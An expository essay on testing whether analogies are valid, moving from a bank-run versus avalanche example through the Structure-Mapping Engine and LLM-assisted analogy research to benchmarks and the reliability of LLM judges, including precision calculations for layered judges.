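This breaks the rule that each element has one counterpart. The advice is no better if we use deposits as the counterpart throughout. A bank with $100 million in deposits and $20 million in cash can pay out 20% of its deposits immediately. A small run of $10 million leaves depositors with less to withdraw, but it also leaves the bank less able to pay them, because its remaining $10 million in cash covers only 11% of the remaining $90 million in deposits.

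### The relation that carries the conclusion

The conclusion rests on one causal relation, which is that a small release makes a large one less likely. To find out whether it holds for banks, we need to know what early withdrawals do to the people who wait. Caballero, in *Runs, Panics, and Contagion*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives a simple model. Every customer deposits 1, and a share $\pi$ of them will need their money early. The bank promises $c_1$ to anyone who withdraws early, keeps enough cash for the share $\pi$, and invests the rest. Each unit invested pays $R$ if the bank waits, but only $L$ if it has to sell early. If a larger share $\lambda$ withdraws, each person who waits receives

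$$c_2 = \max\left\{\frac{R\left[1 - \pi c_1 - \frac{1}{L}(\lambda - \pi)c_1\right]}{1-\lambda},\; 0\right\}$$

Suppose that $\pi$ is 25%, $c_1$ is 1, $R$ is 1.5 and $L$ is 0.5. (These figures are invented.)

| Share who withdraw early | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.50 |
| 40% | 1.13 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 62.5% | 0 |

Anyone who expects half the customers to withdraw should withdraw too, because 1 now is better than 0.75 later. If everyone reasons this way, the run happens simply because people expected it.

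A small avalanche leaves less snow to slide, whereas a small run leaves less money for those who wait, which gives them more reason to run. The model therefore lacks the relation that the conclusion needs and has one that works in the opposite direction. Waiting still pays more than withdrawing when 40% withdraw, so a small run need not be a disaster, but nothing in the model makes the bank safer afterwards.

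The Minneapolis Fed's *Why individual bank decisions make all banks more vulnerable to runs* describes the same mechanism in a model by the economists Amador and Bianchi, where depositors rush to withdraw largely because they fear that others will get there first. The article calls such runs "snowballing", which makes the avalanche sound like a better comparison than it is. A run can also hurt other banks because, according to Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics*, news of it alerts depositors that those banks may be unsound too.

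How far fear spreads in practice is less certain. *Bank Runs*, an article from the Cato Institute, presents contagion between banks as a common belief, and Econlib describes the danger of runs as often overstated. If runs spread less than people think, a small one might do little harm, but that wouldn't make it protective.

### Other differences

The most important disanalogy is that depositors react to what they see other depositors do, while snow on one slope cannot learn what happened on another. Looking for further differences is useful even after finding a serious one, because they may lead to better advice.

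For example, a ski patrol can choose a small slope and close the area below it, but a regulator can't easily decide how many customers will join a run. One remedy that Caballero lists does limit the run, because the bank pays the first few people who arrive and then suspends withdrawals. In the example above, if the bank stops after 25%, everyone who waits receives 1.50 whatever the others do, so nobody has a reason to rush.

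This works because the bank keeps its investments, and the first withdrawals don't relieve any pressure. Although it looks like a small controlled run, it is more like the barriers that hold snow in place on some mountains than the explosives that bring it down. The same source can therefore suggest opposite advice, depending on which part someone uses.

A defender of the original advice might change the mapping and let the snow stand for weak banks. A small run could then close the weakest bank before that bank grew large enough to endanger the rest. This different argument needs its own causal relation. Closing one bank would have to reassure customers elsewhere, but according to Money and Banking, a run would make them more suspicious.

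### A prediction that could fail

"Small runs make the banking system healthier in the long run" is too vague to test. A better prediction is that a bank whose customers withdraw 5% of deposits in one week is less likely to have a large run within the next year than a similar bank without such a week. If fear spreads, the small run should make a large one more likely, so testing the prediction would help decide between the two explanations.

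Historical records might provide some evidence, as the United States had many bank runs before the Federal Reserve was founded in 1913. But small runs probably happen more often at banks that are already weak, which are more likely to have large runs anyway. A researcher could avoid this problem by assigning small runs at random. This would be reckless with real banks but possible in a game where groups of volunteers play depositors over several rounds. The researcher would tell a few players in some groups to withdraw early in the first round, then compare how often those groups and the others later had a full run.

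*Running Out of Bank Runs* treats runs as a coordination problem and reports that depositors who can change their decision after watching others are, in some circumstances, less likely to end up in a self-fulfilling run. A test game that didn't let players change their minds might therefore exaggerate the danger of a small run.

### How the Structure-Mapping Engine works

Software can do part of this checking. *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes a program that implements Gentner's theory of analogy. In the paper's main example, a programmer enters two short descriptions. In the source, water flows through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is higher. In the target, heat flows along a metal bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. The target description includes the coffee's higher temperature, but not the fact that this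 temperature difference causes the flow.

The program finds local matches by pairing every statement in one description with every statement of the same kind in the other. Relations such as "greater than" and "flows" must be identical, while quantities such as pressure and temperature may differ if they play the same role. The program then pairs the objects in those statements. At this stage the pairs can contradict each other. For example, water is paired with heat because both flow, and also with coffee because both are liquid.

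The program combines the pairs into the largest consistent sets, which are those that obey the two structural rules: each element has only one counterpart, and when two relations match, their arguments match too. Here it finds three such sets.

The program scores each pair from its own evidence, then passes 80% of that score down to the pairs it contains. For example, the pair of "greater than" relations has a score of 0.65, so the program passes 0.52 to the pair of pressure and temperature. It combines two pieces of evidence $a$ and $b$ as $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, which brings that pair to 0.712. Objects that belong to a large connected system therefore score higher. Beaker and coffee take part in several matched relations and reach 0.93, while pipe and bar take part in only one and reach 0.63. A set's score is the sum of its pairs' scores.

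| Set | Main correspondences | Score | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pressure–temperature, water–heat, pipe–bar | 6.99 | The temperature difference causes the heat to flow. |
| 2 | diameter–temperature | 3.94 | None |
| 3 | water–coffee | 2.44 | None |

**Inferences.** The program looks for statements about the source that connect to the set but have no match in the target. For the first set, it finds the statement that the pressure difference causes the flow. It replaces each element of the statement with its counterpart in the target and adds the result to the target as a candidate inference. If an element has no counterpart, the program creates a placeholder for it.

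The inference about heat is correct, but the program didn't establish that. Falkenhainer and colleagues write that each inference is only "a surmise", and that the score measures neither validity nor usefulness. The program has no information about water or heat beyond the two descriptions.

The program could easily produce the bad advice when applied to the bank run. If the avalanche description includes the statement that a small release lowers the danger and the bank description has no matching statement, the program fills the gap by inferring that a small run lowers the danger. Adding that a small run *raises* the danger wouldn't prevent this inference. The program's only consistency check rejects an inference that swaps the arguments of a known statement, such as one that makes a planet heavier than the sun. "Raises" and "lowers" are different relations, so the check would miss the contradiction,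 and someone who knows about banks would have to notice it.

### Faster matching, same limits

The original program built every possible consistent set of matches, which can take far too long for large descriptions. *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that starts with the highest-scoring group of matches and keeps adding the next best group that fits. On 52 of 56 analogies, this shortcut found the same best mapping as the full search.

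The newer version also gives each inference two scores. Support measures how much of the mapping stands behind it. Extrapolation measures how far the inference goes beyond the mapping:

$$\text{extrapolation} = \frac{\text{score of the part outside the mapping}}{\text{score of the whole inference}}$$

Forbus and colleagues suggest that high extrapolation may be welcome in brainstorming but unwelcome when comparing familiar situations. This helps decide which inferences to check first, but a well-supported inference can still be false.

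One of their own examples demonstrates this. The source is a block bouncing on a spring and the target is a swinging pendulum. The spring's description includes the fact that a heavier block bounces more slowly, so the program infers that a heavier pendulum swings more slowly. It also infers that the Earth is made of something like steel, because the Earth has taken the place of the spring. The second inference is obviously absurd, but the first would probably fool many people. The standard formulas for frequency show why it is wrong:

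$$f_{\text{spring}} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}} \qquad f_{\text{pendulum}} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{g}{\ell}}$$

The mass $m$ affects the period of a spring but doesn't appear in the formula for the period of a pendulum making small swings. Anyone can check the pendulum result in a few minutes with a piece of string and two different weights.

Donvito and Lieto point out that language models have no built-in rule that gives each element in an analogy a single counterpart. They cite a benchmark of more than 400 scientific analogies on which GPT-4 and related models often chose structurally wrong answers. Their evidence comes mostly from older GPT models, so it is of little use for estimating how often newer ones break the rule. A user can check for violations by having the model write its mapping as a table and running a short script that flags any element with more than one counterpart.

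### When a language model prepares the stories

The Structure-Mapping Engine needs its input as formal statements, which few people want to write by hand. In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write the statements. A separate program then matched the results.

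The language model first splits a story into events, such as "Johnny had too many projects". It then describes each event in more general terms, so Johnny's projects become "tasks workload", labeled "struggle" for their effect on him and "main event" for their place in the story. The matcher scores the similarity of these descriptions using their embeddings, maps the events of two stories one-to-one, and adds up the scores of the matched events. It picks the candidate story with the highest total.

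The researchers used 360 questions about very short stories, with four options each, and 1,096 questions about longer ones, with two options. In the longer set, "near" means that the right answer resembles the original story on the surface, and "far" means that it doesn't. These are the results with Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Short stories | Longer, near | Longer, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% |
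| Language model alone, answering at once | 37% | 52% | 52% |
| Language model alone, reasoning first | 41% | 79% | 42% |
| Matcher, original events | 17% | 67% | 24% |
| Matcher, general concepts | 41% | 67% | 46% |
| Matcher, general concepts and their effects | 46% | 63% | 47% |

The general descriptions helped the matcher. Without them, it relied on the wording and did worse than guessing on both the short stories and the far analogies. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best version of the matcher scored 45% on the short stories, compared with 28% for the language model alone.

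The results on far analogies are much weaker. The matcher outperformed the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, but its 47% accuracy was slightly below the 50% expected by chance. On the longer stories, accuracy rose above chance in every category only when the researchers reduced each story to a single general phrase, which left hardly any structure to map.

The comparison may also underrate the language models, because they had to match events from lists. When Qwen3-8B instead read whole stories and looked for their message, it reached 88% on near analogies and 44% on the short stories, where it was only two points behind the matcher.

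### Errors that enter before the matching

Khojasteh and colleagues found four kinds of error in the lists of events:

- **Missing events.** One story said that Jucy should be content with what Maria gave her, because Maria was at least thinking of her. The model kept only Maria's thought.
- **Changed details.** A neighbour who had just graduated became a worker who had just graduated.
- **Repeated events.** The model listed the wilting of one flower twice, in slightly different words.
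- **Invented events.** A husband realized that his wife was a good partner, and the model added that he decided to be with her.

They describe such errors as infrequent but don't give a rate. The models had more trouble finding the right general description. For example, they turned "Lily told a joke" into "message speech", although the joke's purpose in the story was to overcome a difficulty. They also often misjudged whether a condition was independent of earlier events or resulted from them.

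The matcher can't correct these mistakes because it doesn't have access to the original story. It can also make new ones, such as giving "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" a high similarity because both phrases mention hard work. Larger models would probably extract events more accurately, but that wouldn't fix the matcher's own errors.

The choice of general terms can also decide the result in advance. If a model describes both the avalanche and the bank run as "releasing a small amount of something dangerous", the two will match almost perfectly. But that description assumes that withdrawing deposits releases the danger, which is what the user needed to check. A user should therefore compare each general phrase with the original text before looking at the match.

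### Building what the analogy suggests

In some fields, researchers can build what an analogy suggests and see whether it works. Shen, Druckmann and Zou, whose models compared a drug implant to a leaking tank, did this for four biomedical problems.

The method uses two requests. In the first, a language model lists the objects in a research problem and the relations between them, then finds an analogous problem in another field. It is instructed to match objects by function, not by surface similarity. In the second request, the model searches the other field for an existing method that deals with the shared relations. The process costs about two cents per problem.

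The method produced a much wider range of suggestions than simply asking the models for solutions from other fields. The effective number of domains roughly doubled, to about 5.7, and the effective number of solutions rose from 8.3 to about 16. A language model then used the ten most relevant papers from a literature search to judge whether anyone had already applied each solution to the problem.

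| Share of solutions judged new | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 1.6% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| Request for other fields | 21.6% | 27.2% | 37.9% |
| Two-step analogy method | 50.4% | 58.8% | 68.8% |

A novel solution may still be unreasonable. Four biomedical AI researchers compared 50 pairs of solutions and judged the one from the analogy method more novel in 78% of their votes. But they considered only 67% of the analogy-based solutions reasonable, compared with 86% of those from the simpler request for other fields. The 67% is a rough estimate because they often disagreed about which analogy-based solutions were reasonable.

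In the case studies, the researchers ran the search with Perplexity Deep Research because the other models had invented some sources and code libraries. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, then built one promising solution for each problem.

| Problem | Source | Borrowed method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how individual cells respond to a drug | Consumers responding to an economic policy | Mixture model, which treats a population as a blend of groups | Error in the spread of responses fell from 1.65 to 0.13 when added to an existing model |
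| Find which signals between cells have an effect | A radio receiver picking out a signal | Signal-to-noise ratio | Beat all 14 existing methods on one of two measures, with a score of 0.248 |
| Measure how one half of the brain influences the other | Traffic between communication networks | PCMCI, which looks for causes in data over time | Correlation of 0.73 with the signal from an existing method |
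| Predict the activity of short synthetic strands of genetic material | The value of chess pieces | Piece-square tables | Beat a plain linear model in 11 of 12 comparisons |

The first result is the largest, but the test used one of the six datasets in the benchmark. On its own, the mixture model predicted cells' average response poorly, scoring 0.08 on a measure where the existing model scored 0.47. The combination kept most of the existing model's accuracy, at 0.45, and described the variety of responses far better.

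The brain study is weaker evidence of an improvement. The new method's estimates correlated with the mice's later decisions about as strongly as the old method's did (0.34 and 0.32). Both margins of error included zero, so it isn't clear that either method had any predictive value.

All four solutions worked to some extent, but this doesn't give a success rate, because the researchers chose one promising solution for each problem and didn't build the rest. Even if they had chosen at random, a method that fails half the time would produce four successes about 6% of the time. They also didn't build solutions from the simpler requests. Mixture models, signal-to-noise ratios and PCMCI are general tools, so a good statistician might have suggested them without thinking about consumers, radios or network traffic.

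### Whether a working method makes the analogy valid

The chess case is the best one for examining this question, because the borrowed method is so specific. A chess program can store a table with the value of each piece on each square. The values change during the game. A king, for instance, is usually safest near a corner early on but more useful in the centre near the end. Many programs therefore keep two tables and blend them:

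$$\text{value} = w \, V_{\text{opening}}(\text{piece}, \text{square}) + (1-w)\, V_{\text{endgame}}(\text{piece}, \text{square})$$

The weight $w$ falls from 1 to 0 as the game progresses. At any moment, it is the same for every piece on the board.

The target is an oligonucleotide, a strand of about 20 chemical units that might serve as a drug. The effect of a short pattern of units depends on its position in the strand, much as a piece's value depends on its square. The borrowed method gives the strand two sets of features, one for the ends and one for the centre, and blends them according to distance from the centre.

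| Chess | Strand |
|---|---|
| Piece | Short pattern of units |
| Square | Position in the strand |
| Value of the piece | Effect on the strand's activity |
| Phase of the game | Distance from the centre |

The mapping fails in the last row. A game of chess passes through phases, but a strand doesn't, so the method uses distance from the centre instead. That distance is another way to describe position, which already corresponds to the square. Position therefore corresponds to both the square and the phase, and the weight that was the same for every piece now differs from one part of the strand to another.

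The method still improved predictions, though mostly by small amounts. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured activity. On one dataset the score rose from 0.79 to 0.80, and on another it fell from 0.77 to 0.75. The largest gain was from 0.44 to 0.53. When the researchers added counts of short patterns, the combined model matched or beat the benchmark's best published score on 2 of the 6 datasets under each of two ways of splitting the data. Several of these margins were small compared with the variation between runs, such as a new score of 0.79 against an old one of 0.78, each with a spread of 0.04. On its worst dataset, the combined model scored 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the best existing model.

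Whether the analogy is valid depends on how it is used. Here it only had to suggest that a model should take position into account, and that part of the mapping holds. It would be invalid as an argument that strands have something like a chess opening and endgame. Better predictions wouldn't support that argument, since the method can work just because the ends of a strand differ from its middle.

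To test whether the borrowed blend itself contributes anything, a researcher could keep the two sets of features but shuffle the weights so that they no longer follow the distance from the centre. If the predictions got worse, the particular blend would matter. If they stayed the same, the gain would come from having extra features for position, and the chess analogy would have helped mainly by suggesting those features.

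A failed test wouldn't settle whether the analogy is sound either, because a sound analogy can lead to a badly built method. And if groups in the game with volunteer depositors were less likely to have a large run after a small one, the players might simply have learned that waiting pays. The regulator would then have some evidence that small runs help prevent large ones, but it wouldn't support the comparison with snow.

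## Measuring validity at scale: benchmarks, human raters and LLM judges

Checking one analogy by hand, as with the bank run and the avalanche, takes time and some knowledge of both fields. A company whose tutoring software writes thousands of analogies a day can't check them all that way. It could use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the output of a language model, but it would first need to know how often the judge approves an invalid analogy. Measuring that requires a test set of analogies whose validity is already known.

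### What a test set needs

The set has to include invalid analogies as well as sound ones, because a judge that approves everything would get a perfect score on a set of sound ones. It should also prevent a judge from doing well just by comparing words. These four comparisons for an electric circuit would do that:

| | Shares words with the target | Shares few words with the target |
|---|---|---|
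| **Sound** | "An electric current is like a current of water. More pressure pushes more water through a pipe, and more voltage pushes more current through a wire." | "A circuit is like a bicycle chain. Pushing the pedals moves the whole chain, so the back wheel turns at once, and a lamp lights at once for the same reason." |
| **Invalid** | "An electric current is like a river's current. Some rivers dry up before they reach the sea, so a current can run out before it gets back to the battery." | "A circuit is like a postal round. The bag gets lighter at every house, so each lamp in a row gets less current than the one before." |

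The statements about rivers and postbags are true, but both conclusions are false, because the current is the same everywhere in a simple loop. The letters match energy better, since the charge does give up energy at each lamp. A judge that accepted every comparison with shared words would get two of the four right, the same as guessing. If the set contained only the water and postal comparisons, that judge would get everything right.

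The labels should come from people who know both fields. Far-domain analogies will often need two specialists per item, since few people understand both drug implants and groundwater, for example. The specialists also need to know what the analogy is for, since its validity depends on its purpose. Some targets should have no sound source among the options, to test whether a judge can reject them all.

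### What the existing sets contain

Three of the best-known sets each meet part of this list:

| | AnaloBench | SCAR | ParallelPARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 340 short stories in 47 groups | 400 analogies with about 1,600 correspondences | 310 analogies between scientific processes |
| Invalid items | Three wrong options per question, from other groups | None | Two per analogy: a random process and a reordered version of the right one |
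| Who supplied the labels | The researchers | Five undergraduates from different subjects | Crowd workers |
| People's score | 96% on one-sentence stories, 73% on the longest | 83% in English | 79%, or 92.5% after seeing their mistakes |

For *AnaloBench*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote groups of stories that share a pattern, such as "You can't pour from an empty cup" and "A fallen tree cannot provide shade". Writers had to avoid the topic and words of the original, so the set is a good source of true analogies that don't look alike. But the wrong options are stories from other groups, and nobody wrote them to look tempting. Also, one of the four options is always right, as in the GEB-Bench test by Zhang and colleagues, so a model never has to reject them all.

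GPT-4 chose correctly for 89.1% of the one-sentence stories. When Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the stories to about 10 and 30 sentences, its score fell to 66.5% and 60.7%, compared with 72.5% and 73.3% for people. The human score for the longest stories comes from only 30 questions, so a gap of 13 points could be chance. (The paper's introduction gives this gap as 28.8 points, which doesn't match its own results table.)

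*Beneath Surface Similarity* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCAR, a benchmark that tests mapping. A model receives the parts of two systems, such as a camera and an eye, and must match them, for example aperture with pupil and film with retina. The answer counts only if every pair is right. GPT-4 solved 58.5% of the English analogies, or 64% when given an example and background text, while two graduate students averaged 83%.

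The model doesn't have to decide whether a camera is a good source for explaining an eye. It also gets both lists of parts, so it can find some pairs by elimination. Finding a correct pair doesn't guarantee that the model understands it. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain correspondences that were already correct, only 69% of its explanations were accurate.

In *Teaching Through Analogies*, Barakat and Kochmar (2026) reran the SCAR test on 12 newer models. Grok-4-Fast scored highest, at 78%, which closes most of the gap to people. GPT-4.1-nano and Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest, at 46%. In a breakdown of the gain since GPT-4, the new model added about 11 percentage points and a rewritten prompt added another 5 or 6.

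ParallelPARC is the only one of the three with invalid items that someone designed to be tempting. Sultan, Bitton and colleagues (2024) paired processes such as a bat's echolocation and a submarine's sonar. To make a false version, GPT-4 switched two events that have to happen in order, so that the submarine interprets the echo before it sends out the sound. The words stay almost the same, but the causal order no longer matches the bat's. The researchers then asked models and people whether each pair was analogous:

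| Who answered | Accepted true analogies | Rejected random processes | Rejected reordered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.2% | 92.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 79.7% | 100% | 36.1% |
| ChatGPT | 53.5% | 96.8% | 69.0% |
| People, at first | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| People, after seeing examples of their mistakes | 95% | 100% | 80% |

GPT-4 and the untrained crowd workers had almost the same overall accuracy, 79.5% and 79%, but made opposite mistakes. GPT-4 accepted too much and the people rejected too much, like the models and business students who had to match stories to company problems. Seeing a few examples of their own mistakes made people much less strict, while similar examples barely changed GPT-4's overall accuracy. The 80% in the last row reflects two mistakes on ten items, which is too few to show that people became worse at spotting reordered versions.

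GPT-4 picked the true paragraph 83% of the time when the other options were its reordered version and two unrelated paragraphs, but it accepted a reordered version as analogous 65% of the time when the true one was not shown. Multiple-choice scores, including those from AnaloBench, are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would accept a bad analogy presented alone, as in a chat. These figures are for models from 2023. Barakat and Kochmar did not update them, because they used ParallelPARC only to test the search for sources.

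Even ParallelPARC has no examples of the hardest kind of error, in which only the mapping is wrong, as in the comparison between a battery and a tap. Its description of a submarine interpreting an echo before making a sound is factually false, so a fact-checker could catch it.

Another weakness is that its labels don't measure whether the relations are true. Sultan and colleagues told the workers to judge the relations as written and not to use their knowledge of the subject, because people with different knowledge were giving different answers. This made the labels more consistent, and all three workers agreed on 78.6% of the items. But all three also accepted a comparison between a volcano and an exploding boiler in which "steam heats the liquid inside the boiler". In an ordinary boiler, a fire heats the water to make steam. The workers followed their instructions, since the relations match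 as written, but a student would learn something false from the analogy.

Other sets fill some of the gaps. According to Sultan and colleagues, StoryAnalogy has 24,000 pairs of two-sentence snippets and includes false matches with similar characters or objects. *Scientific and Creative Analogies in Pretrained Language Models* (2022) introduced an earlier set of mappings between distant fields, such as the solar system and the atom. In the most recent set, *ARCANA* (Chen and Wang, 2026), a model has to turn a real object or physical process into a rule for changing a grid of coloured squares. Chen and Wang conclude that far-domain analogy is still an open problem for current models. However, the model must also apply the rule correctly, so a wrong grid doesn't necessarily mean a wrong mapping.

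### How people and a judge scored the same analogies

Barakat and Kochmar also tested how well a judge agrees with people. They divided the writing and scoring of a teaching analogy into four stages. To explain the atom, for example, a model first finds a source, such as the solar system. It then matches the nucleus to the sun and the electrons to the planets, and writes an explanation. Finally, a judge scores the analogy.

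The researchers evaluated the first three stages mostly by comparing each result with a stored answer. This method can't recognize a good analogy that isn't among the stored answers, and it may favour certain models. GPT-4.1-mini's explanations were closest to the stored ones, but this may be because GPT-4 drafted the stored ones and the two models write alike.

For the last stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave each analogy three scores from 1 to 3:

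- **Coherence:** whether the pairing makes intuitive sense.
- **Mapping soundness:** whether parts and mechanisms of the source correspond to those of the target.
- **Explanatory power:** whether the analogy would help a learner understand the target.

Seven graduate students in AI and business then scored 45 analogies in the same way, three for each of 15 targets. Two statistics describe the results. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the people agreed with each other. If $D_o$ is the disagreement among them and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce, then

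$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Spearman's rho compares the judge with one person at a time. It is 1 if both put the analogies in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Score | Agreement among people (alpha) | Judge and people (average rho) | Lowest and highest rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.58 |
| Mapping soundness | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.51 |
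| Explanatory power | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.68 |

The LLM judge's scores matched human scores least on mapping soundness, the measure most relevant to validity. People also agreed least with each other on it, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch came from errors by the judge. The raters were graduate students in AI and business and weren't specialists in most of the subjects, which included platelets, isotope dating and the Bill of Rights. Even perfect agreement with them would show only that the judge's scores reflect what seems sound to those students.

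The students also ranked the three analogies for each target by how useful they would be for learning. They agreed more on this (alpha 0.48), and Barakat and Kochmar conclude that the judge is better at ranking analogies than at scoring them. The evidence for that is mixed, because the judge's correlation with the seven rankings averages about 0.50, which is clearly higher than for the coherence and mapping scores but no higher than for explanatory power. The students' agreement also varied greatly between targets. All seven ranked the sources for platelets (a tiny repair crew, a Band-Aid and beads) in the same order, while their rankings for economics were close to random.

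A bigger problem with using these scores to detect invalid analogies is that the judge's prompt contains only the names of the target and the source, not the mapping between them. The judge must decide whether properties of the source *could* map to the target, and the prompt's first example gives top marks on all three scores to an electric circuit compared with water in pipes. A model that matched the battery to a tap would therefore get the same marks as one that matched it to a pump.

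Another example in the prompt may lead the judge to penalize analogies simply because their domains are far apart. The example compares compound interest to a snowball rolling downhill and scores the analogy 3 for mapping soundness and 3 for explanatory power, but only 1 for coherence because "Domains differ fundamentally."

Across the 12 models, first suggestions averaged 2.46 for coherence but only 1.84 for mapping soundness. If the judge's scores are roughly right, the models were better at finding pairings that sound natural than pairings with many real correspondences. All three scores fell when software picked the candidate whose name was most similar to the target's, which is further evidence that surface similarity is a bad way to choose a source.

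### Why a judge can miss what the generator missed

A model that matches a battery to a tap probably lacks, or doesn't use, the fact that a battery pushes the current. If the same model then judges the analogy, it will miss the error for the same reason. A different model might miss it too if it was trained on similar text.

GPT-4's results on ParallelPARC show how an ordinary evaluation can miss this. Sultan and colleagues also used GPT-4, with 30 labelled examples in its prompt, to filter candidate analogies. It matched the workers' majority vote 85% of the time, and 79.5% of the candidates it rated as likely analogies were right. The candidates didn't include the reordered versions, so these figures might lead a developer to trust GPT-4 as a judge without testing it on them. GPT-4 had written the reordered versions itself, but it accepted about two thirds of them when asked directly, so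 it was evidently more reliable at producing the error on request than at recognizing it.

LLM judges don't always favour their own model's work. Ye and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 did well on the longer stories because it had written them. On 10-sentence stories, GPT-4 scored 66.5% on its own versions and 69.7% on Claude's. On 30-sentence stories, it scored 60.7% on its own and 57.6% on Claude's. Familiar style therefore made little difference, though the task was to choose an analogous story, not to grade an analogy.

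A judge may also reward good writing, which can be a poor guide to substance. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts reviewed research proposals by language models alongside human papers without knowing which was which. The models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A judge that gave much weight to presentation would overrate such proposals, and probably fluent analogies too.

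One could test whether a judge rewards style by writing each mapping twice, once in polished prose and once clumsily. If the polished version of the tap comparison scored higher, the difference would come from the style. Nobody in these studies ran that test on analogies. It would be worth running wherever a single model supplied the quality scores, as GPT-4o-mini did when Shen, de Sousa and colleagues compared ways of making analogies more varied. Shen, Druckmann and Zou at least compared their judge's scores with human preferences.

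### Evidence from judging research proposals

Fluent writing can hide a weak idea in a research proposal, as it can in an analogy. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The test used 92 pairs of proposals. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, and the weakest on about 41%. Guessing would give 50%, and only Fable 5 scored above the range that chance could explain, by a narrow margin. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with the researchers on 77%.

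The models' mistakes had at least two identifiable causes, both of which could affect a judge of analogies:

- **Order.** Swapping the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.
- **The request.** The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but on only 18 pairs.

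A judge of analogies could similarly give a high mark to a comparison between inflation and football because the user asked for football. Showing the judge the analogy without the request would prevent this.

More reasoning helped Fable 5, which improved from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved in both versions of the test.

The experts' 77% applies only to pairs of proposals that one researcher felt strongly about and scored at least two points apart. In the unfiltered first round, researchers who had rated the same proposals agreed on only 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. Discussion between paired researchers did not raise agreement overall. Agreement reached 68% only among judgments that researchers had discussed and marked as strongly confident. Anyone collecting expert labels for analogies should therefore record each expert's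 confidence and expect to discard many of the labels.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Both might have done better with more time. The task is also harder than checking many analogies, because nobody yet knows which proposals would succeed, whereas anyone can look up what a battery does in a textbook. The result is a reason to test a judge of analogies before trusting it, but it doesn't measure how accurate that judge would be.

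Ho, Liu and colleagues built a second test of research proposals, *SoundnessBench* (2026), from 1,099 real proposals with labels derived from reviewers' comments. They report a persistent optimism bias among 12 leading models, which tended to approve flawed methods. GPT-4 erred in the same direction when it approved reordered processes.

### What it means when a judge accepts an analogy

A tendency to approve does more damage when most of the analogies are bad. Suppose that a model writes 100 analogies and 30 of them are sound. A judge accepts 90% of the sound ones and 40% of the invalid ones. (These figures are invented, but Sultan and colleagues estimated that fewer than 30% of the candidates GPT-3.5 wrote for them were sound.)

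| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Invalid | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The judge catches nearly all the sound analogies, but only 27 of the 55 it accepts are sound, so its precision is 49%. In general, if a share $s$ of the analogies is sound, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of the sound ones and $b$ of the invalid ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)b}$$

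Precision therefore depends on the mix of analogies as well as on the judge. In many test sets, half the analogies are sound and half are unsound. The same judge would have a precision of 69% on such a set, and a developer who relied on this figure would expect higher precision than the judge achieves in practice.

The kind of invalid analogy matters even more. In ParallelPARC, GPT-4 accepted 95.2% of the true analogies, 7.1% of the random processes and 65.2% of the reordered versions. In a set of 100 analogies of which 30 were sound, its precision would be about 85% if the other 70 were like the random processes and about 38% if they were like the reordered versions. A single accuracy figure for a judge is therefore of little use unless readers know which kinds of invalid analogy the test contained.

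### Adding a second check

The simplest remedy is to send whatever the first judge accepts to a second judge. Suppose the second has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, so it is no more likely to accept an invalid analogy that the first wrongly accepts than any other invalid one. It would accept 90% of the remaining 27 sound analogies and 40% of the remaining 28 invalid ones, leaving about 24 sound and 11 invalid. Precision would rise from 49% to 68%.

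Judges' mistakes are often not independent. Suppose instead that 20 of the 70 invalid analogies are so persuasive that every judge of this type accepts them, and that each judge accepts 16% of the other 50, which is 8. Each judge still accepts 28 invalid analogies in total, so it does no worse than before when tested alone.

| Checks passed | Sound | Invalid | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 27.0 | 28.0 | 49% |
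| Two judges, independent mistakes | 24.3 | 11.2 | 68% |
| Two judges, same 20 mistakes | 24.3 | 21.3 | 53% |
| Three judges, independent mistakes | 21.9 | 4.5 | 83% |
| Three judges, same 20 mistakes | 21.9 | 20.2 | 52% |

When the judges all miss the same errors, adding a third judge makes the result slightly worse, because it rejects a few more sound analogies but can't remove the 20 invalid ones that every judge accepts.

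The overlap can be measured. If $r$ is the correlation between two equally good judges' decisions on invalid analogies, the share of invalid analogies that both accept is

$$b^2 + r\,b(1-b)$$

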